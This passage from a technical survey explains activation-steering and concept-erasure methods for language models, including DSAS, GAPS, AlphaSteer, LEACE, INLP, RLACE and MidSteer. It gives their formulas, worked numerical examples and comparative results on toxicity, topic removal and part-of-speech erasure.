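The table shows the percentage of toxic continuations on prompts designed to provoke them. Each method's result is for the strength that removed the most toxicity while raising perplexity by at most 5% and lowering the MMLU score by at most 3%. LinEAS is similar to Linear-AcT but trains the maps of all layers together.

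| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| MERA | 13.2 | 4.6 | 15.3 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 |
| CAA | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| ITI | 16.5 | 7.0 | 18.8 |
| ITI with DSAS | 11.8 | 3.2 | 13.8 |
| LinEAS | 9.8 | 6.5 | 15.6 |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 4.0 | 2.3 | 12.8 |

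Adding DSAS lowered toxicity in all nine cases, by 18% to 65% compared with the same steering function without it.

DSAS's lead over the other conditional methods is less consistent. On Qwen 2.5 7B, only one of the three DSAS combinations in the table beat CAST, which also kept the model's full MMLU score. Some of the lead comes from the steering function, since LinEAS without a gate beat MERA, CAST and AlphaSteer on the smallest model. The paper's claim that DSAS dominates the entire range of trade-offs is therefore too strong, but the best DSAS combination won on every model.

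Letting a classifier set the strength can preserve text unrelated to the steered concept. In one example, the developers steered a model away from bananas and gave it the opening of a fairy tale about an old man and his sons. Under plain CAA, the model switched to writing about programming. With DSAS at twice the strength, it kept to a story about an old man with many children.

On 600 new comments, half of them toxic, the probe classified only 76% to 80% correctly. Its probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the comments it gave a 70% chance of being toxic were toxic. But a calibrated probe with this accuracy must often give probabilities well away from 0 and 1. So non-toxic comments of this kind would get between 20% and 36% of the full push on average, and at a strength of 2 that is about half of an ordinary push. Text further from toxicity, such as Wikipedia articles,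 should get much less.

A probe that learns nothing useful returns about 0.5 for every input. The developers confirmed this by adding noise to the training activations, and DSAS then behaved like CAA at half strength. They call this a safe regime because the result is no worse than plain steering. For harmless inputs, though, it is less safe than MERA, which stops steering in this case. DSAS has an optional rule with a similar effect. It multiplies the strength at each layer by max(0, 2A − 1), where A is the probe's accuracy on held-out examples, so a layer whose probe is 50% accurate is not steered.

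### GAPS: one decision per coordinate

Even when DSAS reduces the push, it still applies the whole vector. *GAPS* keeps the token-level gate g, from either CAST or DSAS, and adds two switches for each coordinate d:

h'_d = h_d + alpha · g(h) · s_d · q_d(h) · v_d

The first switch, s_d, is fixed in advance. It is 1 if coordinate d separates source from target examples reliably. To measure this, GAPS treats the coordinate's value as a probe score and computes its AUROC. A coordinate without information has an AUROC of 0.5, and GAPS keeps those that differ from 0.5 by more than 7 standard errors,

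7 · √((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₂))

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of source and target examples. With 700 of each, a coordinate needs an AUROC below 0.39 or above 0.61.

This rule tests whether a difference is reliable, so even a small difference can pass if there are enough examples. With the 5,000 examples per class that GAPS uses for toxicity, an AUROC of 0.55 passes. With the 32 sentences per class that DSAS uses, the AUROC would have to differ from 0.5 by 0.51, which is impossible, so the switch would turn every coordinate off.

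The second switch, q_d, depends on the current activation. GAPS fits a Gaussian to the coordinate's values in each class, and q_d is 1 when the current value is more likely under the source Gaussian than under the target Gaussian. If the source mean is 2, the target mean is 0 and both standard deviations are 1, the switch turns on for values above 1. GAPS would then push a value of 1.5 but not a value of 0.5, because 0.5 already looks like the target.

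GAPS can make a mistake when the two classes have unequal spreads. If the source's standard deviation is 2 instead of 1, a value of −4 is also more likely under the source than under the target, because the source varies more. The coordinate of v is 0 − 2 = −2, so steering at alpha = 1 pushes the value to −6, further from both classes. GAPS could prevent this by checking which side of the target mean the value is on.

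Fereidouni and colleagues, who developed GAPS, tested it on Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 1.7B under the same limits on perplexity and MMLU as in the DSAS comparison, though they measured MMLU by the probability of the right answer. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations:

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 6.52 | 6.42 |
| DSAS | 3.52 | 4.06 |
| DSAS with the fixed switch | 2.06 | 3.18 |
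| DSAS with the current-value switch | 1.26 | 1.86 |
| DSAS with both (GAPS) | 0.48 | 2.32 |

Checking the current value matters more than selecting coordinates in advance. It was the better of the two switches in seven of eight combinations of model, task and token-level gate. The 0.48% toxicity on Gemma is somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the threshold of 7 on that same test, but thresholds from 5 to 9 all gave between 0.40% and 0.70%, far below DSAS alone. Adding the second switch to the current-value check lowered toxicity to 0.48% but raised perplexity from 15.3 to 16.5, compared with 16.1 without steering.

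Removing a topic was harder than removing toxicity. Across seven concepts, such as football and babies, on Gemma DSAS left 68% of the mentions and GAPS left 53%. On Qwen, they left 66% and 59%.

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, also steer selected coordinates, at most 100 in the whole model. To motivate this, they tested Llama 2 7B on yes-or-no questions. Its accuracy was 70.5% without steering, 73.7% with a method that steers whole blocks, and 74.5% when they changed one coordinate of one attention head. That coordinate appears to be the best of 32 they tried, so part of its lead may be luck, but other coordinates in the same head lowered accuracy.

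AUSteer selects coordinates that consistently differ between the two classes and multiplies each by 1 + gamma, where gamma is positive if the positive examples have higher values. It thus sets the strength without a classifier, in proportion to each coordinate's current value. If that value is negative, the coordinate moves in the wrong direction. With gamma = 0.5, for example, a coordinate at −1 that should increase falls to −1.5.

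Both methods work best when a concept is concentrated in a few coordinates. If it is spread over thousands, each coordinate may look uninformative on its own, even though a probe can detect the concept from all of them together. Selecting only some coordinates then loses part of the useful steering effect.

### AlphaSteer: an edit that vanishes on harmless prompts

AlphaSteer has no separate gate. Sheng and colleagues learn a matrix Δ and steer with

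h' = h + alpha Δh

The matrix Δ is chosen so that Δh is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to a refusal vector r for malicious ones. A projection enforces the first condition. Let the columns of H_b be the activations of the harmless training prompts. The eigenvectors of H_b H_bᵀ with eigenvalue zero span its null space, which contains the directions in which these activations have no component. The matrix P projects onto this space, so P h = 0 for every harmless training prompt. Requiring Δ = M P for some matrix M then makes Δh zero for all of them.

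For the second condition, let H_m hold the malicious activations, and let R hold one copy of r for each. Sheng and colleagues find M by least squares with a penalty c on large entries. Writing X = P H_m, the solution is

Δ = R Xᵀ (X Xᵀ + c P)⁺

where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix has none.

This is simpler than it looks. Every column of R is the same vector r, so everything to the right of r in the solution collapses into a single row of numbers, uᵀ, and

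Δh = (u · h) r

AlphaSteer therefore always pushes along the same vector r, with a strength set by the linear score u · h. This score is a linear probe fitted to give 0 on harmless prompts and 1 on malicious ones, with u constrained to be orthogonal to the activations of the harmless prompts.

In two dimensions, suppose the harmless training activations are (2,0) and (−1,0), the malicious one is (3,2), and r = (−1,1). The null space of the harmless activations is the second axis. With a negligible penalty, u = (0, 0.5), so at alpha = 1 steering adds all of r to the malicious activation and moves it to (2,3). A new harmless prompt anywhere on the first axis, such as (50,0), does not move. But steering also adds all of r to an unfamiliar harmless prompt at (5,2), because the harmless training activations had no component along the second axis. An activation at (0,−2) scores −1, so steering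 pushes it away from refusal.

Protection therefore depends on how varied the harmless examples are. With many more harmless prompts than dimensions, almost every direction is used at least a little, so the method has to treat eigenvalues below some cut-off as zero. A higher cut-off leaves more directions for recognising malicious prompts, but it also lets steering move harmless prompts slightly.

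Sheng and colleagues report that AlphaSteer refused more jailbreaks than other steering methods while largely keeping the model's abilities. In the toxicity test above, it did worse than plain CAA on two of the three models. Too few harmless examples is a more likely explanation than overfitting, the cause given in the DSAS paper. If AlphaSteer had the same 32 control sentences as DSAS, they covered at most 32 of the thousands of dimensions, and the projection protected almost nothing else. The paper's reason for suspecting overfitting is that Δ has d² entries for activations of d numbers, but for a given r, the fit determines only the d numbers in u. Sheng and colleagues also designed the method for refusal, whereas the test measured toxicity in open-ended text.

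### Fitting, cost and unfamiliar inputs

| Method | What one fits in advance | Added work for each token at each steered layer |
|---|---|---|
| MERA | An error probe, then a limit on separate labelled questions | One dot product and one scaled addition |
| DSAS | A probe on source and control examples, as well as the steering function | One dot product and one interpolation |
| GAPS | A token-level gate, and an AUROC, two means and two variances per coordinate | A few operations per coordinate |
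| AlphaSteer | A null space and a regression | A full matrix product, or one dot product if one stores u and r |
| Guarded minimum step | A classifier and a steering direction | None, but up to five extra runs of the model per answer |

For a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, AlphaSteer's matrix has 16.8 million entries per layer, while u and r together have 8,192. The best measurements of real speed are for DSAS. On Qwen 2.5 7B with 64 texts in parallel, the model generated 1,696 tokens per second without steering, 1,656 with CAA alone and 1,626 with CAA plus DSAS. With fewer texts in parallel, adding DSAS made generation up to 6% slower than with CAA alone.

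The methods differ more on activations unlike anything in their training data. MERA's edit has no maximum length, so an extreme score produces a very large push, but the push always stops at the limit t. DSAS never exceeds the full push of its steering function, but it applies that push even when little distance remains to the target. AlphaSteer has neither safeguard, because its push grows with the score and does not stop at a target. All three rely on a linear score, which can be high for an unfamiliar harmless input.

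## LEACE: removing everything a linear classifier can read

Concept erasure edits activations so that classifiers of a given kind can no longer predict a concept from them. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues derived an exact solution for linear classifiers in *LEACE* (2023). LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is an affine map computed directly from means and covariances. Of all affine maps that hide the concept from every linear classifier, it changes the activations least on average.

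Researchers developed concept erasure mainly for fairness, such as stopping a classifier from using gender, and for interpretability, where they remove a concept to see how a model behaves without it. The same mathematics can also be used to steer a model.

### When a linear classifier learns nothing

Let x be an activation and z its label, 1 if the concept is present and 0 if absent. A linear classifier predicts z from a score w · x + b. The activations are linearly guarded if, for every convex loss, no choice of w and b gives a lower average loss than the best constant score. A loss is convex if the loss at the average of several scores is never higher than the average of their losses. Log loss, squared error and most other losses used to train classifiers are convex.

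Belrose and colleagues proved that activations are linearly guarded exactly when both classes have the same mean.

Equal class means are enough because the loss is convex, so the average loss within a class is at least the loss at that class's average score. The score is linear, so its average over a class is the score of the class mean. If both classes have mean m, both average scores equal w · m + b, and the classifier's average loss is no lower than that of always guessing w · m + b.

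Equal means are also necessary. Take log loss, and let p be the share of positive examples. The best constant guess gives every input the probability p, with w = 0. At that point, the slope of the loss with respect to w is

average of (p − z) x = p (m − m₁)

where m is the overall mean and m₁ the mean of the positives. If m₁ differs from m, a small step of w towards m₁ − m lowers the loss, so a linear classifier can beat the constant. The slope is zero only if m₁ = m, which makes the mean of the negatives, m₀, equal to m as well.

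The condition has another useful form. The covariance between the activation and the label is

Cov(x, z) = p (1 − p) (m₁ − m₀)

which is the difference in means, v, times a constant. So the means are equal exactly when every coordinate of the activation has zero covariance with the label. With more than two classes, each class gets its own 0-or-1 label, and all the class means must coincide.

The definition is about loss, which is not quite the same as accuracy. Suppose one class has the values −1, −1 and 2, and the other has 1, 1 and −2. Both means are 0, so a logistic regression trained on these values learns a weight of zero. Yet a threshold at 0 puts two thirds of the values in the right class. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) defined guardedness by how much a family of classifiers can reduce its log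 loss, and Belrose and colleagues extended this to all convex losses.

### What an eraser has to do

An affine eraser replaces x with r(x) = P x + b. It moves the class means to P m₁ + b and P m₀ + b, and the gap between them becomes P v. The eraser therefore works exactly when

P v = 0

For several classes, the condition becomes P C = 0, where C is the matrix of covariances between the activation and each label. The means of k classes differ in at most k − 1 independent directions, so an eraser never has to remove more than k − 1 dimensions. For a concept that is either present or absent, removing one dimension is enough.

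This condition is weak. It does not constrain b, and it allows P = 0, which sends every activation to the same point. Keeping everything else is the difficult part, so LEACE uses the eraser that meets the condition with the smallest average squared change |r(x) − x|².

### The LEACE formula

Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations. LEACE has five steps:

1. Centre the activation by subtracting the overall mean m.
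2. Whiten it by multiplying by W = Σ^(−1/2). The coordinates now have variance 1 and no correlations with one another.
3. Project it orthogonally onto the subspace that correlates with the labels, which the columns of W C span.
4. Undo the whitening by multiplying by W⁻¹.
5. Subtract the result from the original activation.

With Q for the projection in the third step, the formula is

r(x) = x − W⁻¹ Q W (x − m)

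If some directions have no variance, Σ has no inverse, and one uses pseudoinverses instead.

We can see why this is the smallest edit by looking at one output coordinate at a time. Shifting the overall mean would only make the edit larger, so the best eraser leaves the mean unchanged. Each output coordinate must then be a linear combination of the input coordinates that is uncorrelated with the label and as close as possible to the original coordinate.

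Whitening turns this into a geometry problem. If u is the whitened activation, a combination a · u has variance |a|², and it is uncorrelated with the label when a is perpendicular to W v. The closest allowed combination therefore comes from removing the part of a that lies along W v, as the third step does.

Each coordinate reaches its own minimum this way, so the total is also minimal, even if some coordinates are weighted more heavily than others. Belrose and colleagues prove this for every squared distance that comes from an inner product.

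For a concept with two classes, the square roots cancel and the formula becomes

r(x) = x − s(x) v

s(x) = vᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m) / (vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

Σ⁻¹ v is the direction that a least-squares probe would learn. LEACE measures the concept along this direction but moves the activation along the difference in means. The shortest edit to a probe's score, described in the previous section, uses the probe's direction for both steps, so it generally leaves a difference between the class means.

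### A worked example

Belrose and colleagues illustrate the formula with four equally likely points, shown here with the two coordinates swapped. The second coordinate x₂ and the label z are each 1 or −1, independently of one another, and x₁ = x₂ + z. The overall mean is (0,0) and the covariance matrix is

Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]]

The label has covariance 1 with x₁ and 0 with x₂. The class means are (1,0) and (−1,0), so v = (2,0).

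The whitening matrix is [[2, −1], [−1, 3]] / √5. It sends the point (2,1) to (3,1)/√5 and the difference in means to a multiple of the unit vector (2,−1)/√5. The whitened point's component along that unit vector is (3 · 2 − 1 · 1)/5 = 1. Undoing the whitening turns (2,−1)/√5 into (1,0), and subtracting this from (2,1) gives (1,1).

The short formula gives the same answer for every point at once. Here s(x) = (x₁ − x₂)/2, so LEACE subtracts (x₁ − x₂, 0) and maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂). The table compares this with two orthogonal projections, one that removes the difference in means and one that removes the direction of the best linear classifier, (1,−1):

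| Point | Label | LEACE | Remove (1,0) | Remove (1,−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,1) | 1 | (1,1) | (0,1) | (1.5,1.5) |
| (0,−1) | 1 | (−1,−1) | (0,−1) | (−0.5,−0.5) |
| (0,1) | −1 | (1,1) | (0,1) | (0.5,0.5) |
| (−2,−1) | −1 | (−1,−1) | (0,−1) | (−1.5,−1.5) |
| Mean squared change | | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Remaining gap between class means | | (0,0) | (0,0) | (1,1) |

The map in the last column makes the smallest change but does not erase the concept. A threshold on what remains still classifies three of the four points correctly. Of the two maps that do erase the concept, LEACE makes a change half as large as the other's.

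A projection is defined by the direction it collapses and the line or plane on which the points land. In an orthogonal projection, that line or plane must be perpendicular to the collapsed direction. Linear guardedness fixes only the collapsed direction, here the horizontal one, so the points can land on any line that crosses it. LEACE uses the diagonal because x₁ tends to be large when x₂ is. Such a projection is called oblique, and it is still a projection because applying it a second time changes nothing.

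The original points have a total variance of 3 (2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂). LEACE keeps 2, while removing (1,0) orthogonally keeps 1. In general, the two methods give the same result when v lies along a principal axis of the data, and otherwise LEACE changes the data less.

An edit that is smallest on average can still damage a particular ability. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) points out that LEACE does not assume that an unrelated task can always be preserved. If two concepts' directions have a cosine similarity of 0.9, removing one by orthogonal projection leaves only 44% of the other's length. A different linear map could keep the second concept whole, but it would have to amplify some activations.

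### What came before

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) is the best-known earlier method. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier to predict the concept, then removed the classifier's direction from the data with an orthogonal projection. They trained a new classifier on what was left and repeated the process until no classifier did better than guessing.

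*Null It Out* tested INLP on GloVe word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, using the 7,500 words most associated with men and the 7,500 most associated with women. A linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly at first and with 49.3% accuracy after 35 rounds. The condition P v = 0 shows that removing a single direction is enough for a concept with two classes, although the paper concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. INLP needs many rounds because it removes the directions that classifiers learn instead of the difference in means. In the example above, the last column of the table shows the result of its first round. A second round would have to remove the diagonal, which would leave nothing.

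*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) introduces RLACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure), which optimises the projection directly. RLACE trains a linear classifier to minimise its loss and an orthogonal projection of fixed rank to maximise that loss. The set of such projections is hard to search, so RLACE searches a larger convex set that contains it, alternating gradient steps between the classifier and the projection.

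Their main test used short biographies with labels for gender and profession. They embedded each biography with BERT, an early language model from Google, and reduced the result to 300 dimensions. The table shows how well linear classifiers then predicted the two labels, in per cent:

| Method | Dimensions removed | Gender | Profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3 | 79.1 |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0 | 79.1 |
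| INLP | 100 | 53.2 | 71.9 |
| RLACE | 1 | 52.5 | 78.9 |
| Guessing the most common label | | 53.5 | 30.0 |

RLACE hid gender by removing one dimension, while INLP had to remove a third of the space and lost 7 points on predicting profession. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* also solved the game exactly for linear regression. The best direction to remove is the covariance between the input and the target, which for a two-class label is the difference in means. But for classification, RLACE relied on its slower search, which does not guarantee complete erasure.

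Spectral attribute removal (SAL) needs no search. In *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022) computed the covariance matrix between activations and labels, used a singular value decomposition to find the directions that contribute most to it, and projected out the top k. On GloVe, removing one direction did not lower a gender classifier's accuracy, and removing two lowered it to 50.2%.

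One direction should have been enough. The likely reason it wasn't is that the theory assumes centred vectors, and the vectors in this test were not centred. Without centring, the matrix also contains the overall mean, which can make up most of the first direction. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) removed only the difference in means and found that this one projection guarded gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP.

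Belrose and colleagues' condition explains why these last two methods work. Removing the difference in means gives P v = 0, and so does SAL if it removes every direction with non-zero covariance. Neither method includes the whitening step, so both ignore correlations between coordinates and make larger edits than necessary.

### Oracle LEACE

If one knows the true label of every input, an even smaller edit is possible. EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE*, a post by the research group behind LEACE, gives the formula for two classes:

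r(x, z) = x + (p − z) v

When the two classes are equally common, this adds half of the steering vector v to each negative example and subtracts half of it from each positive one, which moves both class means to their midpoint. With more than two classes, the method predicts the activation from the label by least squares, then subtracts the difference between that prediction and the overall mean activation.

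In the four-point example, oracle LEACE gives exactly the same result as LEACE, because x₁ − x₂ already reveals the label. The advantage of knowing the label grows as it becomes harder to read. The mean squared changes are

oracle LEACE: p (1 − p) |v|²

LEACE: p (1 − p) |v|² / R²

where R² is the share of the label's variance that a least-squares probe explains. If the probe explains a quarter of it, LEACE's edit is four times as large as the oracle's.

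However, the oracle edit depends on the label, so it can add information about the label to the activations. Suppose that activations are single numbers. In one class they are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and in the other they are 0 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise. No classifier can exceed 62.5% accuracy on equal numbers of the two classes. The means are 0.5 and 0.75, so oracle LEACE adds 0.125 to the first class, giving 0.125 and 1.125, and subtracts 0.125 from the second, giving −0.125 and 0.875. The means are now equal, but the classes no longer share any values, so a non-linear classifier can identify the class every time.

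EleutherAI observed this effect in preliminary experiments, where networks trained from scratch on data edited by oracle LEACE often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. EleutherAI therefore recommends oracle LEACE only for frozen models, which cannot adapt to the trace. Ordinary LEACE computes its edit from the activation alone, so it cannot add information about the label.

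### Gender in BERT embeddings

When Belrose and colleagues repeated the biography test with LEACE, logistic regression could predict gender no better than by guessing. RLACE came close to this result, but INLP did not reach it with an edit of similar size. LEACE was also about a hundred times faster than RLACE.

They then looked at how a profession classifier treated men and women. For each profession, they compared the share of women and of men whose profession the classifier recognised, and combined the differences into one root-mean-square gap:

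| | Profession accuracy | Gap between women and men |
|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, classifier retrained | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Erasure more than halved the gap and lowered accuracy by 2 points, but retraining the classifier on the edited embeddings undid about two thirds of the reduction in the gap. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that men and women have the same average score over the whole dataset. The gap measures differences within professions, and *Null It Out* noted that gender can be hidden from a linear classifier in the dataset as a whole but still be readable among nurses, for example.

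### Part of speech, one layer at a time

Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses a concept by erasing it and measuring how much worse the model performs. The result is informative only if the eraser removes little else. Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech tags, such as noun and verb, from one layer of BERT at a time and measured how well the model still predicted words. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, one fewer than there were tags, as the theory predicts. INLP removed 360 and still left the tags partly readable.

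With LEACE, BERT's accuracy hardly fell until layer 8, and the largest drop came at layer 11. The largest drop with INLP came at layer 6, but it is hard to attribute to part of speech because INLP deleted so many other dimensions.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, ran a fuller version of this test. They erased three kinds of grammatical label and, as a control, removed equally many random directions. The table shows how often BERT predicted the right word, in per cent:

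| Intervention | Syntactic role | Detailed part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| INLP | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| Random, as many directions as INLP | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| Difference in means | 79.5 | 65.4 | 86.9 |
| LEACE | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |
| Random, as many directions as LEACE | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

For two of the three labels, INLP did less damage than random projections, so those results aren't evidence about grammar. INLP used 779 and 765 projections for these labels, and BERT base has only 768 dimensions, so almost nothing was left to read. LEACE and the difference in means removed 12 to 45 directions and clearly did more damage than their random controls.

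LEACE did better than removing the difference in means in tests by Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, although they consider the two methods comparable and recommend trying the simpler one first. A linear probe predicted the labels about equally badly after either method, but removing the difference in means lowered BERT's accuracy by 5 to 7 points more than LEACE did on the two more detailed labels, and by 3 points more on the coarse one, probably because it damaged other information.

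The erasure was also slightly incomplete. After LEACE, probes still identified the syntactic role 14.3% of the time, compared with 11.4% for always guessing the most common role. This could be because the theorem applies to loss rather than accuracy, or because the class means are exactly equal only on the data used to fit the eraser and approximately equal on new data.

### Concept scrubbing

Erasing a concept in one layer does not stop later layers from computing it again. Belrose and colleagues therefore introduced concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer. INLP is too destructive for this because applying it at several layers reduces a model's output to gibberish.

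Like Linear-AcT, concept scrubbing fits its edits layer by layer, which avoids the drift that affects IDEEA's clusters:

1. Run the fitting texts through the model up to the first layer and fit LEACE there.
2. Apply the eraser to those activations.
3. Feed the edited activations to the next layer, fit a new eraser on its input, and repeat to the top.

The test erased part of speech from three LLaMA models and four models of the Pythia family. An automatic tagger labelled about 4 million tokens for fitting and another 4 million for testing. The table gives each model's loss at predicting text, in bits per byte, where lower is better:

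| Condition | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.84 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 2.25 | 3.57 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.26 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 3.44 | 4.17 | 4.69 |
| Token frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

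The random control removed as many dimensions as LEACE and had almost no effect. Belrose and colleagues take the results as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. On LLaMA 7B, SAL raised the loss by 2.55 bits and LEACE by 1.04. SAL removes the same linear information as LEACE, so the extra loss must come from damage to something else. A researcher using only SAL would have overestimated the importance of part of speech by a factor of at least two.

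LEACE's own figures may be overestimates too. On three of the four Pythia models, the scrubbed model did worse than the predictor in the bottom row, which uses only token frequencies. Losing part-of-speech information should not make a model worse than that, so the edits must have disrupted these models in other ways.

The random control is also weaker than it looks. Fewer than 20 random directions out of 4,096 contain less than 0.5% of the variance on average, but the directions that separate nouns from verbs could contain much more. A control that removed the same amount of variance would be fairer. The LLaMA results are more convincing because those models' loss stayed well below that of the frequency predictor.

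In early experiments, scrubbing with LEACE made the activations in some layers grow without limit until the model produced no valid output. An orthogonal projection never lengthens an activation, but an oblique one can, as when LEACE moves (0,1) to (1,1) in the example. The fix is to compare the total variance before and after erasure and, if it has grown, mix LEACE's matrix with SAL's until the two totals match. The mixture still erases the concept because both matrices send v to zero, so any weighted average of them does too.

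In exact arithmetic, this remedy would never be needed on the fitting data. The part LEACE removes is uncorrelated with what remains, so removing it cannot increase the total variance, which fell from 3 to 2 in the example. An increase therefore points to numerical error, perhaps from whitening directions with almost no variance.

Fitting the erasers takes more memory and compute than applying them. Storing the activations of all the fitting texts between layers took up to 500 GB. Recomputing them for each layer avoids this storage, but the computation then grows with the square of the number of layers. The covariances need little memory because one can update them batch by batch. Once fitted, an eraser for a two-class concept requires one dot product and the addition of one scaled vector per token at each layer.

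## Using erasure mathematics to steer

Concept erasure makes a concept unreadable and steering moves it to a chosen value, but both can use the same means and covariances, and researchers have adapted the mathematics behind LEACE to steering. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) replaces one concept with another, and *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) moves one class of activations onto another. In some tests these edits cause less disturbance than simpler ones, but MidSteer works on language models only at two or three times the strength for which its theory holds.

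The difference in aim matters for a behaviour such as toxicity. LEACE moves the means of both classes to the overall mean. If half of the activations are toxic, the activations in each class move on average halfway towards the other class's mean, so non-toxic activations shift towards the toxic mean. Singh and colleagues warn that a model that can no longer tell toxic text from other text might produce more toxic text.

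A small addition to LEACE turns it into steering. LEACE subtracts s(x) v, where the score s(x) is 0 at the overall mean and rises by 1 when x moves by v. To give every activation a chosen score t instead of 0, one adds a constant:

x' = x − s(x) v + t v

In the four-point example of the previous section, x₁ = x₂ + z, v = (2,0) and s(x) = (x₁ − x₂)/2, so the score is 0.5 for label 1 and −0.5 for label −1. Setting t = 0.5 maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₂ + 1, x₂). This moves (0,1) to (2,1) and leaves (2,1) unchanged because its score is already 0.5. Single-vector steering would move (2,1) to (4,1). The class means still coincide after this edit, so a linear classifier learns as little about the label as it does after LEACE.

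### When projection is the same as LEACE

A common way to remove a behaviour is to project out the steering direction,

h' = h − (h · u) u

where u is the difference in means scaled to length 1. Gaintseva and colleagues prove that this is exactly LEACE if the activations are centred (their mean is zero) and whitened. Real activations are generally neither.

The projection still erases the concept in that case, but with a larger edit than necessary. Ignoring correlations doubled the mean squared change in the four-point example. Failing to centre the data can increase it much more. If we shift all four points by (10,0), the projection sets the first coordinate to 0, which removes a constant 10 unrelated to the label. The mean squared change rises to 102, while LEACE's stays at 1.

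Gaintseva and colleagues compared the projection with LEACE by erasing "horse" from the attention outputs at every layer of Qwen 2.5 7B. They multiplied the edit by a strength beta, where beta = 1 is exact erasure. A judge model scored how strongly the answers concerned each subject, from 0 to 10. At beta = 1, answers to questions about horses still scored 8.6 with the projection and 8.5 with LEACE, compared with 8.7 without an edit. At beta = 3, LEACE lowered the horse score to 0.6 and left the scores for five other subjects between 8.3 and 8.6. The projection lowered the horse score only to 3.6 and also lowered the other subjects' scores to between 3.9 and 5.1.

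Whitening therefore made the edit far more selective on this model. It helped less on Llama 2 7B, where LEACE at beta = 3 removed horses almost completely but also cut the other subjects' scores by roughly half or more. The edit had no effect at beta = 1, which shows that exact linear erasure can leave a model's output unchanged. One possible reason is that the residual stream still carries the word "horse" from the prompt past the edited attention outputs.

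### Switching a concept

Instead of removing the covariance between activation and label, one can reverse its sign. Gaintseva and colleagues look for the affine map f with the smallest mean squared change that satisfies

Cov(f(x), z) = −Cov(x, z)

They solve this with Lagrange multipliers, but LEACE gives the answer more directly. For any map f that satisfies the condition, the average of f(x) and x has zero covariance with the label, so it is an eraser. It also lies halfway between x and f(x). The smallest switch therefore goes twice as far as the smallest eraser:

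f(x) = 2 r(x) − x

where r is LEACE. This agrees with the theorem in *MidSteer*, whose matrix is I − 2 W⁻¹QW, compared with I − W⁻¹QW for LEACE.

LEACE maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂) in the four-point example, so the switch maps it to (2x₂ − x₁, x₂). Since x₁ = x₂ + z, the new first coordinate is x₂ − z. The label's contribution has changed sign, its covariance with x₁ has gone from 1 to −1, and x₂ is untouched. The table compares this with a reflection, which subtracts the projection onto (1,0) twice:

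| Point | Label | LEACE | Smallest switch | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,1) | 1 | (1,1) | (0,1) | (−2,1) |
| (0,−1) | 1 | (−1,−1) | (−2,−1) | (0,−1) |
| (0,1) | −1 | (1,1) | (2,1) | (0,1) |
| (−2,−1) | −1 | (−1,−1) | (0,−1) | (2,−1) |
| Mean squared change | | 1 | 4 | 8 |

The smallest switch sends each point to the one with the opposite label and the same x₂. The reflection also reverses the covariance, but it leaves two points in place and moves the other two to where no data lie. The reflection would be the optimal switch if the data were centred and whitened.

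Setting the strength beta to 1 gives erasure, and setting it to 2 gives switching. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) argues that any fixed strength is too weak for some inputs and pushes others outside the range of the data. Its method instead moves the component to the highest or lowest value seen in a validation set. Activation capping similarly uses limits taken from ordinary text.

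### From a swap to a one-way change

The smallest switch works in both directions, so if it makes a model write about motorcycles when asked about horses, it also does the reverse, which users usually don't want. The theorem also assumes that every input belongs to one of the two concepts, but most text concerns neither.

MidSteer (minimal disturbance concept steering) gives each concept its own label. It requires the edited activations to covary with the source label as the original ones did with the target label:

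Cov(f(x), z₁) = Cov(x, z₂)

Write c₁ and c₂ for the covariances of the original activation with the two labels. For one pair of concepts, the smallest affine edit is then

f(x) = x + k(x) (c₂ − c₁)

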